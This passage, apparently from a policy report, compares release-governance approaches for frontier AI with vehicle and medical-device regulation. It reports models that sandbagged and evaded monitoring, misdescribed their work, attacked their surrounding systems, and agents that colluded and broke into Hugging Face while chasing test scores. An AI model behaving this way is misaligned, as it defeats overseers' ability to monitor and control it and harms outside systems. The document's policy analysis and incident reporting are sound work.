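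In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it was still not publishing its research in November. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Sexton's memo had given a figure of $15 million. Either amount is small for the job, since a company with a $1 billion annual budget for AI research spends $10 million in less than four days.

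The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now acting director.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to change or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring it more prominence and money. More money would help, because there is still no standard process for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. But the money would do little for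 developers or the public if the test results stayed private.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute, think tanks from opposite ends of American politics, both say the administration has created a licensing system in disguise. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank, also calls it de facto licensing. The administration answers with the text of its order, which describes a voluntary process and does not authorise licences. It also presents the Fable controls as a response to a particular security report. The controls ended once the company had dealt with the problem.

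The administration's account fits the Fable case better than its critics acknowledge. Anthropic released the model without waiting for permission, and the government acted three days later on new information, which looks more like a product recall than a refused licence. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Exporting the two models did require a licence for 18 days.

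The release of GPT-5.6 fits the critics' account better. OpenAI consulted officials before the launch, held back most of the release at their request, and opened access after they reportedly approved. A formal licence could have produced the same sequence. It is not known what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, and after 12 June the company had good reason not to.

Cato also concludes that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had taken part in testing, so the Fable case does not support that conclusion. It suggests that taking part gives a company little protection.

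Cato dislikes FDA-style approval and does not want it for AI. It still considers the present arrangement worse in some ways, because a regulator created by Congress would have to publish technical reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Two cases in one summer are weak evidence of a system, but if the secrecy continues, outsiders would find it hard to count later cases.

### India's advisory of March 2024

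On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to Indian users. The advisory did not define "unreliable" or "under-tested", specify what evidence would earn permission, or set a deadline for the government's answer. After start-up founders objected, a minister wrote on social media that the requirement was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept a duty to warn users that such models might be unreliable.

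The Indian advisory and the American practice were both flawed because neither told developers what they had to show. But India put its demand in writing, so critics could cite the wording they objected to, and the ministry withdrew it within two weeks. American critics have no equivalent text to challenge, because the order already rejects licensing on paper. India ended the uncertainty for developers by dropping the check instead of writing the missing standard, and this left users with only a warning label.

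### What a missing standard costs

Without a published standard, a company does not know which safety work matters most to the government's reviewers. Suppose a developer finishes a model in September and has one month for further safety work before launch. It could strengthen safeguards against hacking or run more tests of whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. If it doesn't know which the reviewers consider more important, it may do some of each, or spend the month talking to officials.

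A company also has little basis for an appeal, which usually requires a rule that the decision may have broken. Anthropic argued that other models could do what Fable had done. That argument would be strong under a standard based on how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, but irrelevant under one that forbade any working jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that every safeguard now in use has some weakness, so the stricter standard would stop almost all new releases. Nobody outside the government could say which standard applied, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating in private.

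Outsiders also cannot judge whether the government treats companies alike. According to CNAS, AISI needed only six hours in April to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. Anthropic says testers had found none for Fable when it launched. Yet GPT-5.5 faced no export order, as Sexton pointed out. There may be a good reason, such as the greater abilities of the model underneath Fable, but without a standard the public cannot tell a good reason from favouritism.

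Developers face a similar problem with each other. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the company increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A careful company is more likely to accept that disadvantage if it knows its rivals must meet the same standard.

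Officials who believe a model is dangerous cannot wait for a committee to write a standard, and the first European standard for the AI Act took 41 months. That is a good argument for an emergency power, but it had weakened by August, when officials had finished a framework and chose not to publish it. The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the kinds of harm it tests for, who makes the decision, how long a review can last and what a company may do if it disagrees.

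Published standards could build on existing proposals. CNAS wants CAISSI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and match the response to the rating. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it.

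On Anthropic's account, the Fable jailbreak would score low on the first two measures. It might score higher on ease, since the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. With a scale like this, both sides in June would have known which facts they were arguing about, though it would not have ended the argument. The government would need to check any such scale carefully, because the companies would be writing the scale used to judge them.

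An official standard may still come. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to report to him on subjects that include standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In early December government officials met the companies that had signed September's voluntary accord. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies want an independent committee to judge whether they are keeping to the accord, and want it to meet by 31 January 2027.

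## Release in stages

A developer that does not know what standard its model must meet can still release it carefully, by giving it to a few people, watching what happens, and giving more people access if the results are good. The developer learns how the model behaves while mistakes are still small, and outsiders get time to prepare, for example by fixing software that the model could help someone attack.

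### The ladder of access

California uses permits to regulate the release of driverless cars in stages, but no American law sets stages for releasing AI models. The last column of the table therefore lists reasonable demands that developers have no legal duty to meet.

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer can learn | What it can still reverse | What should permit the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
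| Internal use | The developer's staff | How the model behaves on long, real tasks | Almost everything, unless someone steals the model or it acts outside the company | Records of real work without serious unauthorised actions, and tests for dangerous abilities |
| Outside testers | Government bodies and specialist firms | Dangers and loopholes that staff missed | Testers' access | Repairs to the flaws that testers found, and a second round of tests |
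| Selected partners | Vetted organisations, often defenders of important software | Whether the model helps with real work, and what it could do for an attacker | Partners' access, but not what they have already learnt | Safeguards that work on strangers, and time for defenders to make repairs |
| Paying customers, with safeguards | Anyone who pays, without the riskiest functions | Misuse and rare failures | Single functions, accounts or the whole service | Little serious misuse as numbers grow, and proof that the developer can shut the service down quickly |
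| General access | Anyone, including free users | Effects on schools, elections or jobs | The service, though many people now depend on it | Evidence that the model is safe even after someone removes its safeguards |
| Open weights | Anyone, permanently | Only what users choose to report | Nothing | No further stage |

Suppose a model takes an unrequested destructive action once in every 100,000 tasks. Outside testers who run 3,000 tasks have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. If 500 employees each give the model 20 tasks a day, they reach 100,000 tasks in ten working days and have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. A public service that handles 100 million tasks a day would produce about 1,000 such failures on its first day. With two weeks of internal use, the company would probably learn of the problem after one or two failures, provided that somebody noticed them. But employees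 are not usually trying to misuse the model, so the company would learn little about attackers from their work.

Evidence from one stage may not hold at the next. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context, and each new stage changes the context. For example, an argument that relies on the users being fifty trusted banks does not cover release to a million strangers.

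### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English. In February it announced the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared people would use the larger one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected researchers. It published a version with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

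At each stage, OpenAI published weights that anyone could download, so it could not take any of them back. Developers today mostly give access to a single hosted model in stages.

In November OpenAI reported that, in a survey by its partners at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Releasing the full model therefore seemed to add little risk. Other partners found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

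Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and of keeping the model from academics who could have studied its flaws. In August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own version of the full model, three months before OpenAI released the original. They said the computing had cost about $50,000. The lack of misuse doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to wait, because either a harmless model or a useful delay could explain it. The Brown release is better evidence, and suggests that releasing a model in stages delays access only until somebody else releases an equivalent one.

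### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven other launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and the partners' job was to find and repair more. The purpose of this stage was at least as much to give them time for those repairs as to test the model.

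OpenAI took a broader approach that month with its own cyber tools. It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verifying their identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Access based on identity checks can include a small hospital's only security engineer, who would not be on a list of large partners, but it also gives impostors many more chances to get in.

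The White House had opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations, but Anthropic later invited about 150, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. An export order then interrupted access to both.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest stage. Security teams and life scientists can now apply for access through verification programmes, at about a third of the original price. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days to check for misuse. The public version does almost as well as the version for vetted users on ordinary work, scoring 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific tasks compared with 75.3. Anthropic gives only the vetted users' version's results on hacking, where the gap should be much larger.

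Anthropic opened access because it had new safeguards, not because the danger had fallen. The models had become more capable between these stages, so the safety of the public release depended on how well the safeguards worked.

### GPT-6 Astra

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, it paused any internal work with the model if that work did not meet stricter security rules. The company also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI later told customers that staff had then used Astra for weeks before the launch.

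OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and software developers over the following days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the first stage was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. A few days is probably too short to repair much software, though it is enough to catch an obvious fault in the service.

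OpenAI withheld the advanced hacking functions for longer. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. According to Fortune, the first group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name them. In November, OpenAI released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers of a stricter tier called Daybreak Red. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* says that every approved Daybreak Red customer would get the model within weeks and could use its predecessor immediately.

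To support the September launch, OpenAI published several comparisons between Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. Because Astra still failed to refuse 85 of every 1,000 such requests, OpenAI also relies on separate classifiers and on monitoring accounts. In another test, the models faced very hard hacking tasks and had a chance to attack the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did.

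Some of the evidence weighed against releasing Astra. OpenAI found that it was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI released it anyway, with monitoring on every use that involved tools. That may have been reasonable, because Astra behaved better than Sol overall, but OpenAI was expanding its monitoring just after its own tests had shown that safeguard to be weaker.

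### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company was also unhappy with how the model described its work to users. OpenAI never gave that version a general release, and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

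The delay is good evidence that internal results can stop a launch. It happened while OpenAI was competing hard for business customers, so it was probably expensive. But other developers can't learn from Jain's description what standard the model had to meet, and outsiders can't learn whether GPT-6.2 met it by a wide margin.

Companies also judge similar risks differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in August, while Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public. They may have had good reasons to differ, since their models and safeguards were not the same, but there was no common standard for checking their decisions.

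### Trials under supervision

The AI Act has its own form of staged release, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out an AI system under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. The Act originally gave each member state until August 2026 to open at least one.

Suppose a start-up is building software to rank job applicants. The company agrees a plan with the national authority for what it will test and for how long. The authority advises the company and can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced. As long as the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, but the company remains liable to anyone it harms. When the trial ends, the authority gives the company a report, which inspectors should take into account when they check the finished product.

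The Act also allows companies to test some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox for up to six months, which can be extended by up to six more. If the authority does not answer a company's application within 30 days, the company can usually begin testing.

Sandboxes suit products with a single purpose. A general-purpose model becomes part of a product only when somebody builds a product on it, and a trial of a hiring tool would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help with a cyberattack. Frontier developers also have little reason to apply, because they can already release a model in the EU without permission. The Commission's 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal included an EU-level sandbox, run by the AI Office, for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The AI Office knows more about such models than most national authorities do, but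 its sandbox would still test the model only as part of a system.

The closest equivalent for a frontier model is a trial with selected partners, in which the developer supervises itself. A public authority could take over part of the supervision by agreeing with the developer, before the trial starts, on the list of partners and the conditions for adding more.

### Early access as a commercial advantage

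A company with early access to a model like Mythos Preview can repair its software and build products on the model before its competitors can. Anthropic's launch partners included some of the world's largest companies, such as JPMorganChase, while a small bank that competes with it had to wait. Anthropic had a good reason for this choice, since billions of people use software from Apple, Google and Microsoft and benefit when those companies repair it. Anthropic promised to share what it learns, and a developer could reduce the unfairness by requiring its partners to do the same.

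The developer also has a financial interest in who gets access. OpenAI sees sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so the partners it vets are often companies it wants as customers. Limiting a release to trusted partners for longer can therefore be profitable as well as cautious, though this does not make the vetting dishonest.

Governments may also want to control who gets access. In *Locked Down*, Leicht fears that selective access will gradually let security agencies decide who may use the best models. He accepts that the risks are real, but would rather give independent evaluators and civilian agencies some of that power than concentrate it in one place.

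### The last step

Anyone who downloads a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. A model's good behaviour over months on a hosted service is therefore weak evidence that its weights are safe to release, because people who download them may soon remove the safeguards the hosted model had. Toh and Jain would test whether the safeguards survive a deliberate attempt to train them away.

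They also object that people who download a model can combine it with others or connect it to tools, and no one has to test the resulting system before use. This matters much more for a model near a dangerous threshold than for a small teaching model.

### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had not offered anyone access to these agents. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

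A model can be more dangerous before release than after it, because testers often switch its safeguards off. After testing in retrospect, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

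OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company now monitors all such training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored activity, so a smaller laboratory might be tempted to monitor less.

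California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

### Checks before training and internal use

Several proposals would require a check early enough to cover incidents like this one. In 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* focused mainly on internal use when it argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company admits it can't yet make its safety arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

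卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team explains why the run is safe, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains it and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review both, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
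4. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new security flaw that undermines the argument also triggers a plan to pause the runs it affects.

Because a run can be checked again while it is under way, the team has a partly trained model to examine when it asks to continue. This partly answers an old objection to approving training, that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The dissenting report is also a sensible way to stop a team from persuading itself. But OpenAI's own executives hold all the vetoes, and they answer for the company's commercial success as well as its safety.

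The guidelines also leave a gap because they cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI reviews those stages separately, but its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law, applies mainly to externally deployed models and covers internal use only in some cases.

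In October, US agencies including CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency went further, recommending a structured risk assessment before any training run, evaluation or deployment, with work starting only when leaders are satisfied with the risk. According to the National Law Review, these practices are voluntary but will probably become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. If they do, a court could hold a company to them even though no legislature had adopted them.

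Outsiders have begun to examine this early work too. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how they will work on site. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but finds that they will have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can say when a redaction weakens its conclusions.

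Early checks will matter more if the most capable models stay inside the laboratories. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios in November that some unreleased models might never reach the public, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Neither company has announced such a policy, and Anthropic warned that keeping a model internal does not remove the risk. Such a model could write code and run experiments for years without triggering the release reports that California and the EU require.

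## How automated vehicles and medical AI are approved

Regulators have years of experience with software that drives cars and software that helps diagnose disease. Both are narrower than general-purpose AI, and their mistakes can injure people. In both fields, regulators have had to deal with rare failures and with products that change after approval. The vehicle rules also show what goes wrong when a safety standard describes hardware but software becomes the source of danger.

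### Standards written for a human driver

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the US safety standards for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a new car that meets the standards needs no federal approval before sale. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) explains that a 1966 law requires the agency's standards to be performance standards. But the agency assumed that a person would be driving, so some standards refer to a driver or require tests that use human-operated controls.

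For a car without manual controls, a performance standard can work like a design standard. Stopping distance matters whoever is driving, but a car with no pedal can't take a test that starts with someone pressing one, however quickly it stops. NHTSA studied 81 standards for problems of this kind. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists the first changes it has proposed. Cars without manual controls would no longer need windscreen wipers or a display showing which gear is engaged. Another proposal specifies where to put the tyre label on a car that has no driver's side.

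No federal standard yet measures how well a vehicle's software drives. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses modified Jaguars, while Amazon's Zoox builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, according to Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*. Zoox needed a federal exemption because its vehicle lacks those controls. A company whose cars keep their ordinary equipment can avoid the exemption review, even though its passengers depend on software just as much. A compute threshold can create the same problem by subjecting two equally capable AI models to different rules because one developer used more computing than the other.

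### The Zoox exemption

Zoox originally certified that its vehicle met the federal standards. NHTSA investigated that claim and closed the investigation in August 2025, when it gave the company an exemption for demonstrations. As a condition of the exemption, NHTSA made Zoox remove or cover every statement that the vehicles complied.

Zoox needed a broader exemption to charge for rides. The law allows exemptions on four grounds, and Zoox argued that its vehicle met one of them by being at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply with the standards. NHTSA published the application in March 2026 and took public comments until 10 April (NHTSA, 2026). On 31 July, it exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards for two years (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most the law allows. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)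 calls this the second exemption of its type for an automated vehicle, and the first for one that carries passengers.

Under the exemption, Zoox must report crashes and cases where a vehicle stops inappropriately in the road, publish maps of where it operates, and keep its remote operators in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *No driver, not even a steering wheel*. It can't sell the vehicles to the public, and NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

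NHTSA also changed how it sets such conditions. It used to write one fixed set, if any, for the whole life of the exempted vehicles. That works badly for software that may begin on a few slow streets and later handle a whole city. The exemption now requires Zoox to follow a separate operational authorisation, which NHTSA can widen or tighten without starting again. For example, if the first authorisation covered one district in daylight and the company later wanted to drive there at night, officials could review the evidence on night driving and amend the authorisation. The law firm Baker Donelson, in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, contrasts this with a fixed, one-time decision about compliance.

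The agency still had to judge the vehicle's overall safety without a federal standard for driving. It began work on one in March 2026, and its administrator expects to finish the first such standard before the Trump administration ends. Meanwhile, it relies heavily on crash reports. Companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the cars drove, but individual reports can reveal a fault. By July 2026, these reports and those on driver-assistance systems had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls.

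### Rules that judge the driving

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted requirements for automated driving systems, meaning the hardware and software that do the driving. A system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the work took roughly ten years.

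A manufacturer of automated vehicles has to support its safety claims with a safety case and show that it manages safety properly inside the company. It tests the system in simulation, on closed tracks and on real roads, and must give reasons to trust the simulation. After launch, it has to keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting what it finds. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, a Japanese official explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks.

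EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require safety documentation from the manufacturer as well as tests, because the systems are so complex. A car can pass twenty set manoeuvres and still fail at a junction that the tests didn't include. A UN forum has been drafting guidance with examples to help authorities judge safety cases consistently.

The forum put identical rules into two international agreements. Under the older one, from 1958, countries accept each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one can be sold in another without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*). They are expected to start bringing the rules into national law, but can decline if they give written reasons, according to NHTSA's *Proposal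 for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). American law requires federal vehicle standards to use objective terms and tests, and it is hard to see how "a convincing safety case" could meet that requirement by itself.

The 1958 version was not yet in force in December 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the version can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. Connected Automated Driving had expected it to take effect about a month after its July article. More than a fifth of the parties, or at least 13 of 62, would have to object to block it, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

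The forum also had to amend about ninety older regulations to cover vehicles without a driver. The FIA, the international motoring federation, supports the new rules, but its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls them the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can drive safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act makes a company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself,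 but remains responsible for things such as insurance and seat belts.

Parliament decided who is responsible for automated vehicles, and roughly how safe they must be, before officials had written the detailed requirements. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

### California's permits

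California uses a series of steps to control where and how companies may operate automated vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) handles the first three steps, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

| Permit | What it allows | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Tests on public roads, with a trained person ready to take over | $5 million of insurance or equivalent security, driver training and crash reports |
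| Testing without a driver | Tests with nobody at the controls | A remote link to the car, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and notice to local authorities |
| Deployment | Use by the public beyond testing | Evidence that the car can obey traffic law in its stated conditions, and proof that it meets federal standards or has an exemption |
| Paid driverless service | Fares from passengers | A passenger safety plan and regular data on trips |

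The commission also issues pilot permits for free rides. Waymo received California's first permit for driverless testing in October 2018 and permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. Zoox still needed state permits to charge fares in California after it received its federal exemption.

Each permit applies within the company's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may drive itself. A company can leave out motorways or fog until it has evidence of how the system performs in them. Limiting the domain shortens the safety case and gives officials limits they can check. For example, if a permit covers one district at speeds below 35 miles an hour, a car driving itself outside that district or above that speed violates the permit.

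Regulators can also move a company back to an earlier stage. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Three weeks later the DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let it continue testing with safety drivers. The DMV also accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The crash happened less than two months after the commission had approved paid rides across the city, and it showed that the permit system had allowed cars with a dangerous fault onto public roads. The system did give officials a quick way to stop the service, but their decision depended on evidence that the company held.

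### The 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, RAND Corporation researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) explain why regulators can't simply wait until test driving proves that a car is safe. In 2013, American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula used for AI safeguards, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

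A single death during the trial would raise the required test distance to about 435 million miles, even if the death happened by chance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for a hundred cars.

In April 2025, California's DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. Human drivers average more than 90 million miles for every death. Testing over 50,000 miles can reveal that a car brakes for shadows or gets stuck behind parked vans, but provides almost no direct evidence about fatal crashes.

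Regulators accept a safety case and limit an automated car's operation while evidence accumulates. The limits reduce the number of situations the safety case has to cover and the number of people exposed if it is wrong.

Less serious crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It calculated that they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80 per cent fewer with any injury, than human drivers in the same cities. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, also by the company's researchers, also found fewer injury crashes.

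The record is much weaker on deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 127 million miles of human driving would result in about 1.4 deaths, so a total of zero, one or two would show very little. It is reasonable to expect a car that avoids most serious injuries to avoid many deaths too, but this is an inference from the injury record.

The choice of human driver for comparison also matters. Waymo compares its cars with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Britain's standard is a careful and competent driver, which is a harder test. Crash totals can also miss particular faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and dangerous but may cause no crash for years.

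Adding up the miles also assumes that the car stays the same. Waymo's total covers many versions of its software, and an update that improves most journeys could introduce a new fault at roadworks. The company can look for such faults by replaying old journeys in simulation, but somebody still has to decide how much of the earlier record applies to the updated software.

### One medical use at a time

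The FDA approves a medical device for an intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for, and who operates it. For many devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, usually with clinical trials.

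IDx-DR shows how much specifying an intended use can simplify a test. The software examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018, the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route for use with a specified camera in adults aged 22 and over who had diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of this damage.

The company tested the software on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, it agreed with the FDA that the software had to identify at least 85 per cent of the people with more than mild damage and clear at least 82.5 per cent of the others. The software identified about 87 per cent and cleared about 90 per cent.

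The software therefore missed about 13 of every 100 people with the condition. Whether that is acceptable depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. Many people with diabetes don't have regular eye examinations, so a quick check at their usual clinic could find damage that nobody was looking for. The same error rate might be unacceptable if the software replaced a specialist for patients who had already lost some sight. The FDA needed an intended use to judge whether detecting 87 per cent of cases was good enough.

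The approval rests on a numerical performance standard that one small company could test in one trial. *Certified Safe* proposes a similar list of requirements for each frontier AI model, but developers and officials would have to agree on thousands of uses before agreeing on pass marks.

### Changes agreed in advance

A significant change to an approved device normally needs a new submission to the FDA. That rule suits a metal hip joint better than software that its maker can improve every month. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The company can then make changes that follow the plan without another submission.

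The FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, divides a company's plan for changing its device into three parts. The company first describes the changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how it will deliver the update to users. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect one another.

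Suppose the maker of a retinal test wants to support a second camera next year. In its plan, the company might commit to collecting images from 600 new patients, retraining the software, and releasing the update only if it meets the original pass marks on both cameras. The company can release the update and keep the records if it passes, but it can't lower the pass mark and try again under the same plan if it fails. Detecting glaucoma as well would be a new intended use, so the company would have to go back to the FDA.

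The FDA reviews the method once, before it sees any results. This saves time for both sides and gives the company a reason to decide what would count as failure before it has a product to defend. But this works only if the company knows which changes it wants to make, and the developer of a general-purpose model often can't say which new abilities another month of training will bring.

### Language models and medical claims

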